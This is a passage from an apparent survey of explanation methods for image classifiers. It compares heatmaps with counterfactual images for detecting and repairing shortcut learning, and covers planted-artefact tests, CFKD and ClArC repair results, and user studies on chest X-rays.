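The measures described so far cannot rank a heatmap against a counterfactual image. A deletion area of 0.21 cannot be compared with a flip rate of 94%, because deletion area is computed from a heatmap's ranking of pixels and flip rate from running the edited image through the classifier. A test that covers both explanations first has to put them into the same form. Researchers have turned the counterfactual into a heatmap, planted a shortcut that either explanation should reveal, and used both explanations to make predictions about new images.

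### Turning the counterfactual into a heatmap

The easiest way to convert a counterfactual into a heatmap is to take the absolute difference between the original image and the counterfactual at each pixel, $|x-\tilde{x}|$.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) compared such difference maps with Integrated Gradients on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, brain MRI scans, and pressure recordings of the oesophagus displayed as images. They made counterfactuals with a diffusion model and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. For each map, they measured the percentage of total brightness that fell outside an annotated outline of the disease, so lower scores are better.

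| Map | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference map, diffusion | 91 | 97 | 90 |
| Difference map, VAE | 87 | 97 | 89 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| Integrated Gradients, VAE counterfactual as reference | 72 | 88 | 61 |

The difference maps did worse than even Integrated Gradients with a plain black reference. The two methods scored about the same on only one measure, which tests how well a map ranks the pixels inside the outline above the others. On that measure, the VAE difference map scored 0.33 for the oesophagus recordings, and the best version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.32.

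Subtraction loses information about the classifier, because a difference map records how much each pixel changed and not how much the change affected the score. Suppose a counterfactual of the invented X-ray dims the hospital mark by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, thins the haze by 0.2 and brightens the shoulder by 0.3. The shoulder then looks more important than the haze, although the classifier does not use the shoulder. The absolute value also hides whether a pixel became lighter or darker, and the viewer no longer sees what clear lung would look like. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues list the ability to show changes in colour or image quality among the strengths of counterfactuals, but a difference map of such a change highlights the whole image.

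Some of the poor scores are due to the generator. Unlike the VAE, the diffusion model in this study produced healthy versions of the images without using the classifier's feedback, so its difference maps contain no information about the classifier. In a separate experiment, Geiger and colleagues drew a tumour-shaped object into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to find it. The original of each altered scan is an exact counterfactual, and subtracting it would leave only the drawn tumour, so a difference map from a perfect generator would pass the overlap test too.

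Geiger and colleagues also ran deletion tests but decided not to rely on them. They took a heatmap, blanked everything outside the annotated outline, and expected the classifier's confidence to fall quickly when the remaining pixels were removed. This did not happen as expected on any of the three datasets. The fill that replaced the deleted pixels may have produced unnatural images, or the classifier may use information outside the outline, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. If the classifier does use information outside the outline, the overlap test would penalise a faithful map. Their comparison therefore ranks the maps by plausibility, and it ranks them by faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the regions the annotators outlined.

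### When the annotation decides the winner

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025) state this assumption outright in *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals*. Their classifier detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in CT scans. On one slice of one patient's scan, they compared a counterfactual with plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM. The counterfactual and the plain gradients identified the visible fluid, but the other two methods did not. They conclude that Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM fail if the classifier is correctly using the fluid, and that otherwise the results only conflict.

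The explanations were supposed to establish whether the classifier uses the fluid. The counterfactual gives some evidence that it does, since the edit shrank the fluid and lowered the classifier's prediction. But Cohen and colleagues warn that their autoencoder may tie relevant features to unrelated ones, so the edit could have changed something else as well. Across 77 scans with effusion, the edits lowered the average prediction from 0.24 to 0.15, whereas scans without effusion averaged 0.05. Memory limits confined each edit to 12 slices, which may explain the remaining gap. The classifier may also respond to something the edits didn't change.

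That possibility is realistic for this disease. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) shows a chest X-ray classifier that correctly diagnosed pleural effusion by relying on medical devices, which were common in the training images of patients with the condition. If the CT classifier did the same, the faithful heatmap would fail a comparison with the visible fluid.

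### Planting a shortcut

Testers can avoid the assumption by controlling what the classifier learns. They add a mark to the training images of one class, check that the trained classifier responds to it, and look for it in each explanation.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted one of three artefacts in chest X-rays used to diagnose cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the bottom. They trained separate classifiers with the artefact in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the images with the disease and in none of the others. They evaluated only images whose prediction changed when they added the artefact, so they knew the classifier was using it.

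Their first measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that are among the explanation's top 10%. Their second is how similar the explanations of the same image are with and without the artefact. As the planting rate rises, sensitivity should rise and similarity should fall. The table shows each measure's correlation with the planting rate.

| Method | Confounder sensitivity | Similarity |
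|---|---|---|
| Attri-Net | 0.65 | −0.83 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | −0.65 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.14 | −0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.13 | −0.44 |
| Gifsplanation (counterfactual) | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| LIME | 0.00 | −0.03 |

The highest correlations are better than they look, because even a method that covered none of the artefact at 0% and all of it at every other rate would reach only about 0.7. Its coverage could not keep rising with the rate.

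The counterfactual method, Gifsplanation, ranks near the bottom, but the table doesn't show that attribution is more faithful than counterfactuals. Attri-Net, at the top, also depends on counterfactual images. It is itself a classifier. A GAN trained to produce counterfactuals makes a map for each disease, and a logistic regression predicts the diagnosis from that map. Its explanations therefore describe Attri-Net, while the other five methods explain a standard network. LIME and SHAP rank at opposite ends of those five, although both grey out patches and fit a linear model.

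The result also depends on the shape of the artefact. SHAP was extremely good at finding the small tag, which a single superpixel can cover, but struggled with the vertical lines. Gifsplanation edits an X-ray through an autoencoder, so if the autoencoder cannot redraw the image without the tag, Gifsplanation cannot reveal the tag, even when the classifier depends on it heavily. The top-10% rule also turns the counterfactual back into a heatmap, and the subtraction this involves loses information. Gifsplanation dates from 2021, so the result is weak evidence about diffusion methods.

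A counterfactual-based explanation can also reveal effects the researchers didn't intend. The follow-up paper *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a model trained on X-rays with the text "CXR-ROOM1" added only to images of cardiomegaly. The text was clearly legible in the model's overall explanation for cardiomegaly and faintly visible in the one for edema. The paper attributes the faint text to the two conditions occurring together.

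Earlier tests of attribution maps alone gave results that seem to conflict. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), maps of images with a planted background had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 (1 means identical) to the map expected from a classifier that uses the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) casts doubt on whether such maps help a practitioner who doesn't know what to look for. The two findings are compatible, because a tester who plants a shortcut already knows where the map should be bright.

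Newer designs refine the 2023 study. Sun and colleagues correlated their measures with the planting rate, but a classifier's reliance on a shortcut does not necessarily rise in step with that rate. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block at rates from 0 to 100% and measures each classifier's accuracy on images without the block. Attribution to real features, such as facial ones, should fall as this accuracy falls. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which explains classifiers that use both images and text, keeps only inputs where the prediction follows the planted shortcut despite contrary evidence, then scores the overlap between the explanation and the shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) pools attribution maps over a whole dataset. It divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses permutation tests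 to compare the rankings of three models, so a single odd image has little effect.

### Checking predictions about new edits

*ExSum* (2022) points out that when people see a watermark highlighted in a heatmap and conclude that the classifier relies on watermarks, they mean that it would do so in any image that contains one. That conclusion predicts how the classifier will behave on other images. A tester can write down such predictions, edit the images and run the classifier, without asking an expert where the disease is.

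The invented X-ray has an original score of 3, and its Shapley heatmap gives 4 points to the haze and 3 to the mark. Someone who reads a feature's points as the drop in score when it is removed would predict a score of −1 without the haze. The counterfactual shows the X-ray without the mark, labelled "no pneumonia". Someone who takes this to mean that only the mark matters would predict that clearing the haze changes nothing.

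| Edit | Actual decision | Prediction from the heatmap | Prediction from the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| erase the mark | changes | undecided (score of 0) | changes |
| clear the haze | changes | changes | stays the same |
| do both | changes | changes | changes |
| brighten the shoulder | stays the same | stays the same | stays the same |

Each explanation leads to three correct predictions out of four. A tester would prefer the counterfactual after editing only the mark, but the heatmap after editing only the haze.

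The counterfactual's one error comes from the reader's assumption, because the image provides no evidence about the haze. If the tester counts only edits that the explanation directly covers, the counterfactual is right every time but covers one edit in four. The tester has to decide how much to penalize an explanation for the edits it doesn't cover. The heatmap also needs a rule for how to read it, since a Shapley value need not equal the drop from any single removal. The test can still rank the two explanations for a stated purpose, such as predicting what happens when the mark disappears, if the tester fixes the edits and the reading rules beforehand.

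*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) builds a test from such edits. A CycleGAN turns the original image into one that the classifier assigns to another class with a probability of at least 80%. The program then copies regions of the original back into this counterfactual, starting with those a heatmap ranks highest. The score is the area under a curve that plots how far the original class's probability recovers against the size of the copied region. Copying avoids the grey patches of the deletion test because the fill comes from a realistic image of the same scene.

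Suppose the counterfactual X-ray removes the haze and the mark and brightens the shoulder, and each of these three regions covers a third of the image. The classifier gives it a pneumonia probability of 0.02. Restoring the haze raises the probability to 0.27, and restoring the mark as well raises it to 0.95. A heatmap that ranks the haze first, the mark second and the shoulder last scores 0.55. A difference map that ranks the shoulder first and the haze second scores only 0.24, because restoring the shoulder has no effect. The test puts difference maps and attribution maps on the same scale and checks both against the classifier.

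The test can only assess what the generator changed. If the CycleGAN had left the hospital mark in place, copying the mark back would have had no effect, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted it would have scored lower. Eckstein and colleagues also computed their own maps with the counterfactual as the reference input, and these beat conventional maps on all three of their datasets. Part of the advantage may come from the test using the same pair of images as their maps.

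Image edits can also test written explanations. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) asked vision-language models to answer a question about a photograph and name the visual feature behind the answer. An image editor then altered that feature, for example by turning a yellow traffic light green, and the model answered again. A second language model judged whether the new answer fitted the edit and whether the new explanation reflected it. Each cited feature scored 1 if both were true and 0 otherwise.

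Over 120 examples, the average scores for five models ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing the language model that planned and judged the edits lowered Gemini's score to 0.56, a drop about as large as its lead over the runner-up, so the ranking is less certain than the averages suggest. Switching image editors changed the score by at most 0.03. Still, the editor doesn't use the tested model's gradients, so its edits are not tuned to that model's weaknesses. The same editors could supply neutral test images for heatmaps and counterfactuals.

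### Explanations that combine the two

Many researchers have combined heatmaps and counterfactuals instead of ranking them. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020), an early example, computes counterfactual explanations from three attribution maps without generating an image. The maps highlight regions that make it easy to tell the predicted class from another.

*Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes Counterfactual Contrastive Explanation (CCE), which answers questions such as "Why a flamingo rather than a spoonbill?" CCE adjusts the image's pixels to lower the flamingo score and raise the spoonbill score while keeping all other scores nearly constant. It then computes Grad-CAM's weighted feature maps for the original and adjusted images, keeping negative values, and subtracts one from the other. Cells whose values fall from the original to the adjusted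 image form a positive map, and cells whose values rise form a negative one. In the flamingo example, the positive map highlights the body, which the two birds share, and the negative map highlights the head, where they differ. This pixel adjustment resembles a standard adversarial attack, with no generator to keep the adjusted image realistic. The user sees only the heatmaps.

Wang and colleagues scored CCE by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. On ResNet-50, a common image network, CCE scored 40.06, just ahead of the best rival's 39.95. That score came from a mixture of the two maps, and the positive map alone scored 39.33, below three of the rivals. According to the appendix of *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, they chose a mixing weight of 0.7 because it gave the best result on this same measure. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 lowered the score by 0.19 and 0.69, both more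 than CCE's lead. CCE also won by a wide margin on a measure they introduced, which rewards a large fall in the target class's score with little change in the others, but CCE's search optimises almost exactly that.

In a user study, 100 engineering students saw a classifier's results for ten images, along with heatmaps from three methods. They ranked the maps by how well each convinced them of the result, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence averaged 4.34 for CCE, 4.02 for Grad-CAM and 2.93 for I-GOS, another attribution method. The differences were statistically significant, and 92% of the students said the contrastive explanation had increased their confidence in the model. The study measured how persuasive the maps were, so a misleading map could score well. The students never had to predict what the classifier would do or recognise when it deserved less confidence.

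Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, compare an image with a group of real images, such as X-rays of healthy people. The classifier's last convolutional layer describes each image by a list of numbers, one for each feature map. If $z$ is the list for the image in question, $\hat\mu$ the average list of the reference group and $S_v$ a matrix that records how the group's lists vary, the weights for the feature maps are

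$$w=S_v^{-1}(z-\hat\mu).$$

When the features vary independently, each feature's weight is the image's distance from the group average on that feature, divided by the group's variance on it. Li and colleagues give the example of a student who fails a language test. The pass mark depends more on writing than on reading, but this student writes as well as the average student who passed. DiffCAM therefore attributes the failure to reading, while Grad-CAM would attribute it to writing.

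DiffCAM's formula uses neither the classifier's score nor its decision boundary. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because the method also works for networks that produce no class labels. But as an explanation of a decision, DiffCAM can be wrong, because it can highlight features that did not affect the decision. For example, if a patient has a pacemaker, nobody in the reference group does, and the classifier's final layer gives pacemakers no weight, DiffCAM would still highlight the pacemaker.

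Most of the tests of DiffCAM could not detect this error because they compare its map with human annotations and don't use the classifier. On pneumonia X-rays, DiffCAM's overlap score was 0.492, against 0.467 for Grad-CAM. On photographs of similar bird species, it located the distinguishing body parts with a precision of 0.61, against 0.56 for CounteRGAN, a GAN-based counterfactual method. In a test that does use the classifier, by removing highlighted pixels, DiffCAM did about as well as other methods.

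Geiger and colleagues keep Integrated Gradients unchanged but use a counterfactual as the reference input. In the oesophagus recordings, missing pressure shows up as dark areas that barely differ from a black reference, so using one can hide disease. The counterfactual is a healthy version of the same recording, which differs from the original only in those areas. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the attribution error is at most a constant times the distance between the reference and a perfect counterfactual. A closer reference therefore lowers the upper limit on the error but does not necessarily reduce the error itself.

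Whether an attribution map reveals a shortcut depends on the counterfactual used as the reference. A healthy version of the invented X-ray would probably still carry the hospital mark. With that image as the reference, the score rises from −2 to 3, and Integrated Gradients attributes all 5 points to the haze and none to the mark. The arithmetic is correct, but a radiologist would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the mark. A reference without the mark would reveal the shortcut, so a developer needs maps from several counterfactuals, including some that remove features unrelated to the disease.

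Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, show the user the counterfactual image along with scores for how much each of a set of described features changed from the original. Averaging these scores over many images gives an overall picture of the classifier. The user can still see information that would be lost by subtracting one image from the other, but a feature that changed only because of the generator can still get a high score.

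## Can the explanations be acted on to repair a classifier?

An explanation can be actionable in two senses. It can tell the person affected by a decision what to change to get a different one, which researchers call algorithmic recourse. Recourse suits loan applications, where an applicant can ask for a smaller loan or wait until her income rises, but it suits few image classifiers, because people usually can't change what the image shows. A patient can't choose to clear the haze from her lungs, for example. An explanation can also tell a developer what to change in the classifier. This use matters more for images, and experimenters can measure an explanation's value for it by repairing the classifier and counting how many errors the repair removes.

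### Repair with counterfactual images

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, repair classifiers with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a method first published in 2023. It needs a trained classifier, its training images, a program that makes counterfactuals, and a teacher who knows the task but not necessarily any machine learning. One round has four steps:

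1. The program edits each training image until the classifier assigns it to the other class.
2. The teacher compares the original with the edited image and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the edit is a false counterfactual, and the program adds it to the training set with the original image's label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

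Suppose the program erases the hospital mark from the invented X-ray that has both haze and a mark. The score falls from 3 to −1, and the decision changes to "no pneumonia". A radiologist sees the same hazy lung in both pictures, so the program adds the edited image to the training set with the label "pneumonia". The classifier gets this image wrong until it learns that haze without a mark is still pneumonia. If the program clears the haze instead, the radiologist agrees that the label should change, and the program discards the image. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, such true counterfactuals usually resemble images that the training set already contains in large numbers, so adding them would make the imbalance worse.

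In one of that study's designs, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of 800 training images, which left only 8 images in each of the two groups that contradicted it. In the pneumonia example, those groups would be pneumonia without a mark and healthy lungs with one. A network can memorise eight images and keep using the shortcut for everything else. CFKD adds new images to these groups, and it still worked when Bender, Delzer and colleagues started with both groups empty.

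Validation accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop the repair, because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. CFKD therefore tracks feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. If the radiologist accepts 30 out of 100 before the repair and 90 afterwards, the classifier's decisions now depend much more on the lungs.

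### Measuring the gain

The result of a repair depends on how many errors there were to begin with, so researchers report the share of errors removed:

$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{1-\text{accuracy before}}$$

Accuracy is measured on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If a classifier gets 60% of these right before the repair and 84% afterwards, its error rate has fallen from 40% to 16%. The gain is the share of errors removed, in this case 24/40, or 60%. A negative gain means that the repair increased the error rate.

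Bender, Herrmann and colleagues ran CFKD with four programs for making counterfactuals. The gains are percentages.

| Images and shortcut | SCE | ACE | FastDiME | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, copyright tag | 69.6 | 37.8 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Tissue (Camelyon17), hospital | 22.0 | 7.0 | 16.3 | −3.8 |
| Square, background | 93.4 | 0.0 | −3.3 | 9.3 |

A high flip rate did not make a program useful for repair. On the tissue images, DiME flipped 93% of the decisions, but using it for repair made the classifier slightly worse. Repair with SCE, which flipped only 53%, removed over a fifth of the errors. DiME's edits to these images almost never changed the feature that dominated the classifier's decisions (its dominant rate was 2.1%), so the teacher had little to correct.

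The teacher in these experiments was a simulation with perfect knowledge of the task. The experiments compared counterfactual programs only with one another, not with any attribution method.

The gains vary a good deal between studies. When Bender, Kunz and colleagues repeated the Square test in 2026 with four random seeds, DiME's average gain was 69.1 instead of 9.3, and FastDiME's was 66.3 instead of −3.3. ACE averaged 38.8, with a standard deviation just as large. In the October 2025 study, ACE raised accuracy on the smiles with a copyright tag from 51.4% to 79.4%, almost matching SCE's 79.6%. SCE came first among these four programs every time, but overlapping teams ran all the tests, and its lead is much less certain than it looks from one table.

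In 2026, DiDAE, which edits one direction of a foundation model's representation at a time, did better than SCE on two of the three datasets. Its gain was 35.5 against SCE's 23.4 on blond hair, and 35.0 against 22.2 on tissue. However, DiDAE's tissue result varied by 10 points between seeds, and SCE's figures for both datasets come from a single run. SCE did better on Square, with 90.6 against 77.0.

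Gain measures how well an explanation helps repair a classifier, which is only one of its uses. When Bender, Herrmann and colleagues switched off the mechanism that makes SCE's second counterfactual differ from its first, the gain on Square fell only from 93.4 to 89.9. One good counterfactual per image was nearly enough for the repair, but a person trying to understand the classifier from it alone might have missed the alternatives.

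### How much the teacher matters

In the October 2025 study, the simulated teacher was a second network trained on data without the shortcut. A developer who had such data could train her classifier on them directly, so the network is only a substitute for a human expert. Bender, Delzer and colleagues compared the network with a human teacher on Square, using a weaker shortcut and one round of CFKD. The human teacher also improved the classifier, but less than the network did. A teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the improvement came from the teacher's judgments and not just from having more images.

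A human teacher may have to judge thousands of image pairs. DiDAE reduces the work because each of its counterfactuals comes from a known direction. The teacher looks at a collage of edits along one direction and gives a single verdict that covers all of them and also applies to other classifiers. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals for each combination, 10 decisions replace 3,000. On Square, this did not reduce the gain, which was 80.1 compared with 79.2 when a simulated teacher judged every image. On blond hair, the gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9 because each direction mixes several properties, and a single verdict accepts or rejects them all.

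### Repair from heatmaps

Attribution maps have been used to repair models for longer than counterfactuals have. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that find an artefact in the data and reduce its effect inside the network.

A single heatmap with a bright corner could be an accident, so Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes an LRP map for every image in the dataset and groups similar maps together. In a test with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all the other digits were white. The maps of the zeros formed two clear clusters, one for zeros that the classifier recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. On the X-rays, one cluster would probably contain the maps with a bright corner, and a person could look through it and label all its images "marked" at once.

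The next step is to find the direction that represents the mark inside the network. One version uses the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate the internal representations of marked and unmarked images. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) recommends a pattern-based direction, which is less affected by noise. For a mark that is either present or absent, this is the average representation of the marked images minus that of the unmarked ones. Both groups should come from the same class, or the direction will also include the difference between healthy and diseased lungs.

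Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then adjusts every image's representation $a(x)$ along this direction $h$. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) writes the adjustment as

$$a'(x)=a(x)+\gamma(x)\,h,$$

where $\gamma(x)$ brings the image to the average level of the unmarked images. If unmarked X-rays average 0.2 along a direction of length 1 and this one measures 1.7, then $\gamma$ is −1.5. A sister method, A-ClArC, gives every image the mark instead and trains the network further, so that the mark no longer tells the classes apart. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) builds both methods into a repeated cycle of finding and correcting biases.

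Suppressing the mark doesn't by itself teach the classifier to use anything else. In the invented example, a hazy X-ray without the mark scores −1, so if P-ClArC makes every X-ray look unmarked to the network, the classifier will never diagnose pneumonia. It needs further training to separate that −1 from the −4 of a clear, unmarked lung. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* warns that P-ClArC alone will not improve performance on new data, because the network's weights never change.

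Suppression can also damage features the classifier needs. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) found that the direction of an artefact can be closely related to the direction of a whole class, so removing it pushes images across the decision boundary. It therefore applies the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the artefact is present or the classifier predicts a particular class.

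*From Hope to Safety* avoids the projection. Its method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), trains the network further with a penalty on how strongly the score $f$ responds to the artefact:

$$L_{RR}=\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot h\big)^2$$

Suppose the full mark is one unit along $h$ and the score rises steadily with it. On the hazy X-ray the mark adds 4 points, so the slope is 4 and the penalty, its square, is 16. Training lowers the penalty by flattening this slope, while the ordinary training objective keeps the classifier accurate by encouraging it to use the haze.

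Other methods apply the penalty directly to the pixels, which requires someone to mark the irrelevant regions in every image. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use a vision-language model to mark these regions instead. They select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since shortcuts tend to make it confident. They then compute a SHAP-based heatmap for each image and divide the bright areas into a few clusters. The vision-language model identifies the irrelevant clusters using an expert's short description of each class. Further training then penalises the classifier for responding to the pixels in those clusters.

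The method was tested on knee X-rays in which half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones carried a hospital tag. With GPT-4o as the language model, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose by 16 percentage points. With GPT-5, which recognised the tag correctly every time, it rose by 20 points. Overall accuracy did not fall. Discarding images until all groups were the same size helped the worst group more, but lowered overall accuracy considerably.

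Koebler and colleagues also showed heatmaps from before and after the repair to 18 people with a data science background, who found the later maps closer to their expectations in 86% of cases. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the training directly penalised responses in the regions that looked wrong.

### Both routes on the same shortcut

The October 2025 study corrected the same faulty classifiers with counterfactuals and with the ClArC methods. It reports average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to four groups of test images (each of the two classes, with and without the shortcut). A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 50%, because it gets two groups right and two wrong.

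| Images and shortcut | Before repair | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, background | 51.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiles, copyright tag | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, apparent sex | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tissue, hospital | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 65.9 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD performed best on four of the five datasets. The follicle dataset is the most realistic case, because nobody deliberately added the shortcut. Biologists distinguish growing follicles from immature ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and the classifier had learned to use size instead.

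RR-ClArC's win on tissue is surprising, because the hospitals in this dataset differ mainly in the colour of their images. Bender, Delzer and colleagues argue that attribution maps can miss shortcuts such as a change of colour, which has no particular location. But the researchers gave RR-ClArC perfect labels for the hospital, and it computed the direction from those, so it didn't have to find the colour on a heatmap. The table therefore compares two ways of removing a known shortcut, and provides little evidence about whether heatmaps would have revealed it.

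Bender, Delzer and colleagues consider these labels an unfair advantage for CFKD's rivals. The labels do help the rivals, but CFKD also had help from the simulated teacher, which had learned from data without the shortcut. The experiment doesn't show which kind of help is more useful. For some faults, a developer may not need an explanation. On blond hair, retraining the last layer on equal numbers from each group reached 77.5%, better than either ClArC method.

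*Reproducibility study* replaces the perfect labels with ones SpRAy derives from heatmaps. It concludes that SpRAy performs poorly when the shortcut is complex or the contradicting groups are very small, and that CFKD is the most consistent method overall. It also warns that choosing settings for any of these methods is unreliable, because each small group has only two validation images, so its accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Both authors, Delzer and Bender, also worked on the October 2025 study, and no outside team has yet confirmed the ranking.

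Bender, Kunz and colleagues ran another direct comparison on simple classifiers built on a foundation model. They either removed the shortcut's direction from the representation and retrained the classifier, or kept the representation and used counterfactuals along that direction for CFKD. Removal gained 53.4 on Square and 22.6 on blond hair, while CFKD gained 84.7 and 70.6. They think a foundation model stores a concept in several overlapping directions, so deleting one leaves the others, while training on the counterfactuals makes the classifier ignore the concept wherever it appears.

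### Finding a shortcut nobody planted

Developers often don't know which shortcuts to look for. Bender, Kunz and colleagues used DiDAE to search for them in their classifier of freight and passenger cars, which uses features from DINOv3, an image foundation model. Of the 6,144 directions in a public dictionary, the one that changed the most decisions edited the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. The second edited the rail tracks, a shortcut that nobody had reported for this task.

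The first author acted as the teacher and marked the tracks as irrelevant. One round of CFKD then raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a gain of 21.6. This is very weak evidence of a repair, because the test set contained only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the original classifier misclassified one of each. Correcting one freight car adds 1/28 to its group's accuracy and therefore 0.9 points to the average of the four groups, more than the whole improvement.

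The repair of the fireboat classifier, which had a planted water-jet shortcut, is more convincing because accuracy improved mostly on images without a jet, where the shortcut could not help. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on those images and from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with a jet.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built SAIA, a language model agent that searches for shortcuts without a dictionary by running experiments on a classifier. This applies the earlier advice to query the model directly. SAIA proposes a feature the classifier might depend on, generates or edits images to vary that feature, and records the classifier's scores. After reaching a conclusion, it describes ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, has an image generator make them, and checks the predictions.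 If the predictions fail, it revises the hypothesis and repeats the process. In one case, it concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears in educational settings, but the test images showed that the high scores came from a child interacting with the bear.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with known dependencies, made by lowering an object detector's score whenever a chosen attribute was absent. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents that did not check their own work. When a second language model was asked which description was closer to the truth, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time for strong dependencies, where 50% would be a tie. SAIA also found dependencies in widely used models. The image model CLIP recognised teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and YOLOv8, a detector trained for autonomous driving,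 relied on crosswalks to find pedestrians. A full run cost at most about three dollars.

SAIA does worse with unexpected dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Its developers suspect that the language model's assumptions limit the hypotheses it generates. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might do better with one of the much stronger models released since.

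SAIA also tends to miss the second feature when a classifier needs only one of two, and a stronger language model may not fix this. It found both features in only one out of five such models, probably because it stopped after finding the first. It did better on models that required both features, such as a detector that only recognized wooden benches on a beach, and found both in four out of five. SAIA reports dependencies but leaves the repair to the developer. If either wood or a beach was enough for a detector and the developer trained it to ignore the wood, it would still depend on the beach.

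## Do the explanations help people understand a classifier?

SAIA checks its conclusions about a classifier by predicting how the classifier will score new images, and researchers can test people's understanding in the same way. Besides this forward prediction task, researchers sometimes ask participants to name the features the classifier relies on or to describe how it works. They often also ask how satisfying an explanation is and how much participants trust the classifier, but people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood.

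Few papers on counterfactual explanations test them with users. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey of 127 such papers, in which fewer than a third included any user evaluation and only about 7% compared competing methods.

### Heatmaps and counterfactuals on the same X-rays

Mertes and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They recruited 118 people online, only eight of whom had any experience in health care, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Each group saw a different kind of explanation for the pneumonia classifier's decisions: counterfactual images from *GANterfactual*, LRP heatmaps, or LIME maps showing the five most important patches. A slider faded the original X-ray into the counterfactual or the heatmap.

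Each participant saw twelve X-rays. In pilot tests, people had tended to assume that the classifier reasoned as they did, so participants first gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the classifier's. After each prediction, they learned what the classifier had decided. It had misclassified six of the twelve X-rays, so someone who diagnosed pneumonia perfectly and assumed the classifier did too would have been right about only half of its decisions.

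The table shows the counterfactual group's advantage as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

| Measure | Against LRP | Against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's decisions | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Confidence in own predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
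| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | not significant |

The advantage in prediction is very large. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 1.47 means the average person in the counterfactual group did better than about 93% of the LRP group. The counterfactual group was also more confident, but only about the predictions it got right.

Mertes and colleagues attribute the difference to the texture of the haze, which a heatmap can't show. People who saw heatmaps often overlooked the haze and wrote that the classifier looked at the heart, the spine or the armpits.

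The scores for these descriptions are weaker evidence than the predictions. Participants got a point for mentioning opacity as a sign of pneumonia and another for mentioning clear lungs as a sign of health. This scoring assumes that the classifier uses opacity, which the researchers inferred from the labels in its training data. If the classifier had also used a hospital mark, participants would have got no point for noticing it. The counterfactual group had watched haze appear and disappear twelve times, so they were likely to mention it whether or not it caused the classifier's decisions.

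### Reading the answer off the explanation

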